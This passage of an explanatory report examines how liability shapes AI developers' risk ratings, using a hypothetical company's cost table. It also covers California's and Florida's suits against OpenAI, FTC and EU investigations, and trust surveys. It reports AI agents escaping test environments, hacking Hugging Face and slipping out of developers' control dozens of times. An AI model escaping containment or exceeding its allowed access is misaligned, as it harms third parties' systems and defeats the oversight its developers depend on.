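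Halden was free to stop monitoring, but telling the people who depended on the monitoring would have been legally safer. Someone who knew in April that it had ended could hardly claim to have relied on it in June. Halden left the rating and the promise in place, which gave people a reason to keep relying on a safeguard it had dropped.

Plaintiffs' lawyers have begun to bring negligent undertaking claims against AI companies. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI* (2026) includes one alongside claims of product liability, ordinary negligence and unfair competition. Lawyers evidently think the claim is worth making, but a court may not accept it.

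### When an honest rating costs more than silence

A company that keeps a risk tier but stops requiring the safeguards attached to it can be worse off in court than if it had no tier, because the rating proves that the company knew of the danger and the former requirement shows that it knew of a precaution. This gives companies a reason not to rate their models candidly.

The size of this effect depends on how courts treat a company that never rated its model. Suppose, with the earlier figures for Halden unchanged, that it would lose a $200 million lawsuit 60% of the time if it had rated the model Severe and dropped the safeguard. If it had never rated the model, it would lose 30% of the time, because the patient would find it harder to prove what Halden knew. If it had kept the safeguard and harm occurred anyway, it would lose 20% of the time.

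| Halden's choice | Yearly chance of harm | Chance of losing in court | Expected damages | Cost of safeguard | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rating, no safeguard | 5% | 30% | $3.0 million | None | $3.0 million |
| Severe rating, safeguard kept | 1% | 20% | $0.4 million | $4.0 million | $4.4 million |
| Severe rating, safeguard dropped | 5% | 60% | $6.0 million | None | $6.0 million |

A company that cared only about these costs would avoid rating the model, although this would leave the public facing five times the risk. Once the company has issued a rating, however, keeping the safeguard costs less than dropping it. Liability can therefore give companies more reason to follow a tier they have published, while discouraging them from publishing one.

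The result changes if courts treat a developer that chose not to test a plainly powerful model just as harshly. Not testing would then carry a 60% chance of losing and an expected cost of $6 million, and the cheapest choice would be to rate the model and keep the safeguard. Courts can hold people responsible for dangers they should have known about, so 30% may be too low an estimate of the chance that a company that avoided testing would lose.

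California now requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments when they release a new model. But a company can still set its top threshold so high, or define it so vaguely, that its assessments rarely show a model crossing it.

In American courts, an accident victim generally can't use a company's later improvements to a product to prove that the company was negligent, because companies might otherwise hesitate to fix things. No equivalent rule protects a frank danger rating made before an accident. Lawmakers could create one for companies that both issue the rating and keep the matching safeguard, which would preserve the incentive to be candid without excusing Halden.

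So far, fear of lawsuits has not stopped every severe rating. OpenAI rated Astra Critical and Anthropic told investors about its research threshold, although both had lawyers who could see the legal risk. But nobody can observe the ratings companies decided not to issue, so the deterrent effect could still be large.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November 2026 over the July attack on Hugging Face. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reported that Bonta wants the court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up profits from those he considers risky.

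The title page of the California Attorney General's *The People of the State of California v. OpenAI Foundation* cites the unfair competition law and the state's public nuisance law, which lets officials act against conditions that endanger the community. It does not cite Senate Bill 53. The unfair competition law allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, so 400 violations would match the $1 million maximum for a single breach of Senate Bill 53. If a court counted each misled customer as a violation, OpenAI could owe far more under the older law. The state also would not have to prove which provision of a framework OpenAI broke.

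Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped. He calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". He also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies, and that it has told his office that it lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times.

He argues that OpenAI understood the danger, because it had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, and that it misled the public by saying it tested its models in secure, monitored environments. The warnings and assurances do more damage together than either would alone, because the warnings make a claim of surprise less plausible and the assurances make the company easier to accuse of deception.

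OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the suit appeared to single out the company for a problem every major AI lab had identified. He said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports since the attack and strengthened its safeguards. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) reports that Bonta accuses OpenAI of withholding information from his investigation and answering subpoenas with "self-serving blog posts". Pusateri said the company had engaged constructively with Bonta's office. The case was less than three weeks old in early December, and no court appeared to have ruled on any allegation.

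The Florida Attorney General has separately sued OpenAI under the state's deceptive-practices law, alleging that the company falsely assured users that ChatGPT was safe. The Attorney General also seeks to hold its chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable. The case concerns harm to users, including self-harm, more than capability thresholds, but it relies on the same principle that a company must not promise safety it does not provide.

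### Federal and European investigations

The FTC has been investigating Anthropic and OpenAI since the summer of 2026. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) that the agency confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed both companies over possible breaches of consumer protection law. The subpoenas reportedly covered safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to Axios. The subpoenas and testimony demands are requests for evidence, and the FTC had not publicly accused either company of breaking the law by early December.

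The FTC doesn't need a special AI law to compare what a company told consumers about its safeguards with what the company did, much as a court would with Halden's website. Anthropic has warned that the investigation could be expensive and force it to change how it designs its models.

On 4 December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly before the end of the month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. The Next Web reported in October that the Commission had already asked the companies how they test and contain their models (*EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*).

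Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers this kind of testing. If they are right, the EU's larger fines would not apply to the stage of development where the July attack began. California's law does cover some internal risks. It requires a developer's framework to describe how the developer manages catastrophic risk from its own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

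### What surveys show about trust

Americans had little confidence in AI companies even before the disputes of 2026. The Pew Research Center surveyed 5,410 American adults in August 2024 and about 1,000 AI experts that summer and autumn for *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025). About six in ten adults and more than half of the experts had little or no confidence that US companies would develop and use AI responsibly.

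The public was about equally doubtful that the government would regulate AI effectively, so people who distrust companies' self-regulation wouldn't necessarily trust a threshold just because a regulator enforced it.

Americans seem to want rules for AI. Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a policy organisation, surveyed roughly 3,100 American adults in spring 2025, and 80% wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. Because the question combined safety with data security, some people may have been thinking mainly of privacy. The question also didn't cover whether companies' own rules would be enough.

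Other Gallup polling, for Bentley University, found that 31% of American adults trusted businesses "some" or "a lot" to use AI responsibly in 2025, up from 21% in 2023. Companies were publishing and revising their safety frameworks over the same period, but the question covered all businesses that use AI, and most respondents had probably never read a framework. Greater familiarity with chatbots could explain the rise just as well.

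*Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (Scharowski, Benk and colleagues, 2023) provides more direct evidence about labels. It reports interviews with 12 people and a survey of 302 others about a label showing that an AI system had passed an audit. The label increased people's trust and their willingness to use the system, especially when the stakes were high. This is encouraging for honest labels, but it also suggests that a company could gain trust from a label after the checks behind it had ended, as long as nobody noticed.

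However, a certificate of good practice is different from a warning such as Critical. The experiment did not test whether a severe tier would frighten people or reassure them that the company is watching for danger.

No study appears to have isolated how public trust changes when a company keeps a risk tier but removes its mandatory safeguards. The surveys above came before Anthropic's February 2026 revision and the Hugging Face attack, so they don't measure reactions to either. An experiment could test this by showing all participants the same severe rating, then telling one random group that the safeguards are mandatory, another that the company has dropped them, and a third nothing about them. If the third group trusted the company as much as the first, people would be assuming that the rating still made safeguards mandatory.
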